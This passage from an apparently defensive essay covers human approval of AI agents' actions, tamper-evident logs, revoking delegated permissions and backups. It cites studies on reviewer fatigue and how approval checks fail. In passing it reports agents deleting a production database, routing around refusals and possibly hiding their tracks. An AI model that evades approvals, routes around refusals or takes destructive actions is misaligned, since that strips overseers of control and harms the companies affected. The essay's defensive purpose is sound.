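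Every approver has to read something about the request, so a strict version of this test would flag nearly every approval. Parisel lets the company set a threshold based on how sensitive and how widely separated the systems are. A simpler precaution is for the approver to fetch the evidence itself. An agent that approves refunds could look up the order in the shop's records and ignore the requester's summary.

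### How carefully people approve

A human approver doesn't share a model's weaknesses, but can stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated approver blocked 89% of the same commands.

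Anthropic had a stake in this result, because it was making automatic approval the default. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The decline over a session is therefore more convincing than the 13.6% figure.

The detailed results suggest that a tired person adds little to an automated check. The automated approver let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding more tired people wouldn't help much either. Three independent reviewers who each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch about 35%, if any one of them could refuse a command.

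*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the others. The sample was not representative, but the gap between how developers review code and how they review actions matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

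Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments they wrote on specific lines fell by 22%. The study did not measure the code's quality directly, so some of this trust may have been justified. The typical wait for a review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, so a slow approval does not necessarily mean the reviewer was careful.

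The approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave them too little information, often because it showed a command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

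*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that requests show whether the user could recover from the action. It also warns that agents look for another route after a refusal, so refusing a command may block only one way of doing the same thing.

People seem to pay attention when the question is worth answering. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that users read the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approving plans as one way to reduce the number of requests. Another is to let an agent act freely inside a sandbox, which Anthropic says cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. This is safe only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

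### Which actions can wait

Split keys were impractical in escrow because access had to be fast, but a company can slow down only the few agent actions that justify the delay. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an email outside the company, need stricter limits than reversible ones, such as drafting the email.

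The cost of delay matters as well. For some typical actions, the two considerations suggest the following controls.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Cost of an hour's delay | Reasonable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a customer database | Only from a backup | Usually none | Several approvals and a waiting period |
| Create an administrator | Yes, but not what the administrator has already done | Small | A second person's approval |
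| Refund $40 | Usually | A slightly annoyed customer | Automatic, with a daily limit |
| Restart a failed server | Yes | Customers can't use the service | Automatic |
| Cancel an agent's access | Yes | Possibly severe | Any one person, immediately |

As the last row shows, the company should require several people to grant dangerous access but only one to stop it, because a false alarm usually leads to nothing worse than some lost work.

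A waiting period helps even if the approvers are careless. The hosting company could make a deleted database unavailable immediately and wait a week before erasing it. With that rule, the agent that deleted PocketOS's data in nine seconds would probably have caused only a short interruption.

### Emergency access

Sometimes a company needs administrator rights when the approvers are asleep or the broker has failed. Many companies keep a "break-glass" account for this, named after the glass over a fire alarm. The account is a master key, because it can't depend on the systems it is supposed to repair and so has to bypass some of the usual controls.

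The account is tolerable because people almost never use it. The company can store the credential offline, in a safe in the building, and replace it after each use. Opening the account should alert several people, and whoever opens it should not be able to silence the alert. If staff open the account every week, it has become an ordinary master key with weaker controls, and the company should find out which permission staff are missing.

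Parkinson and colleagues describe a scheme from 2010 that gave each employee a budget for exceptional access and punished those who exceeded it. Punishment wouldn't deter an agent, so software would have to enforce the limit. Denying agents emergency access altogether would be safer still, since an attacker can easily claim an emergency in an email.

### Records that the agent can't change

To keep an agent from hiding its tracks, as the Athens intruders did, the service that carries out its actions should write the log entries and send them to a separate system that the agent's credentials can't access. Parkinson and colleagues rely on an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter or remove old ones.

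A log can expose tampering if each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An intruder who controlled the log system could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the company also has to keep a copy of the latest one outside that system.

A useful entry records who asked for the action, which permission allowed it, exactly what the agent did and what the approver knew at the time. With those details, an auditor can compare the access that the company granted with the access its agents used:

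- If an agent has never used a permission, the company can probably remove it.
- If an agent did something that no permission covers, someone may have forged a credential or found a way around the controls.
- If an agent used a permission far more than usual, someone should find out why.

The first group is likely to be the largest. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts and other identities on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Some unused permissions are still necessary. A company that hasn't restored a backup in three years still needs permission to do so in case it loses its database.

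The log also needs protection from unauthorized readers, because it may contain passwords and customers' messages. The FBI breach showed that intruders can reach stored surveillance results without reaching the tools that produced them.

### Withdrawing access that an agent has passed on

Cancelling an agent's credential doesn't necessarily stop what the agent has started. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can keep working after its parent has changed the plan, and that a stored copy of data can remain after the right to read it has ended.

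To withdraw access fully, the company needs a record of which agent passed which permission to whom. Suppose agent A passes a permission to B and C, each of them passes it to D, and the company then cancels B's permission. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that lets D continue as long as one independent route remains, here through C. That is sensible if the company has no more work for B. But if an attacker had taken over B, B may already have sent D hostile instructions, so the company should also suspend D until someone has checked it.

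The services that accept the permission also have to learn about the cancellation. A service that asks the issuer before every action will stop accepting the permission at once, but all work halts if the issuer goes down. A service that trusts a signed token until it expires can keep working during an outage. But if the token lasts 15 minutes and a hijacked agent acts every nine seconds, the agent can take up to 100 more actions after the cancellation. A reasonable compromise is to ask the issuer only before actions that would be hard to undo.

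Wei and Xiong report that one system verified chains of delegated permissions in about 0.22 milliseconds per handover. Contacting a distant issuer takes longer, but verifying the chain should rarely slow an agent noticeably.

After a hijacking, the order of the steps matters:

1. Stop issuing anything new to the agent and its sub-agents.
2. Cancel the agent's permissions and every permission that came from them.
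3. Hold any queued actions, and check whether unfinished ones went through before trying them again.
4. Search the log for accounts, keys and tokens that the agent created, and cancel those too.
5. Replace every secret that the agent could read.

If the company starts with the second step, the agent may create new credentials as fast as the company cancels the old ones.

### What backups add

Withdrawing access can't undo a leak. A bank may be able to reverse a payment, but a published customer list stays public.

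Deletion is different because a copy can repair it if the copy survives, as PocketOS's disaster backups did. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of gaining the power to delete the database. If the same credential can delete the backups, the chance of losing both is also 1%. If the backups need a different credential with an independent 1% risk, the chance falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. An administrator account that can delete both would bring back much of the risk, whatever credentials the agents hold.

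Separate credentials don't help if the backup copies the damage. If an agent quietly changes prices for a month, every backup from that month will contain the altered prices. The company therefore has to keep some backups for longer than a problem is likely to go unnoticed, and practice restoring them.

A backup also gives thieves another copy to steal. Encrypting it prevents a thief from reading it, but if the company loses the key, it can't read the backup either. In 1998 Abelson and colleagues mentioned secret sharing as one way for a business to avoid this. The method suits backup keys especially well because the company seldom needs them and can usually wait an hour to find three of the five people who hold the shares.
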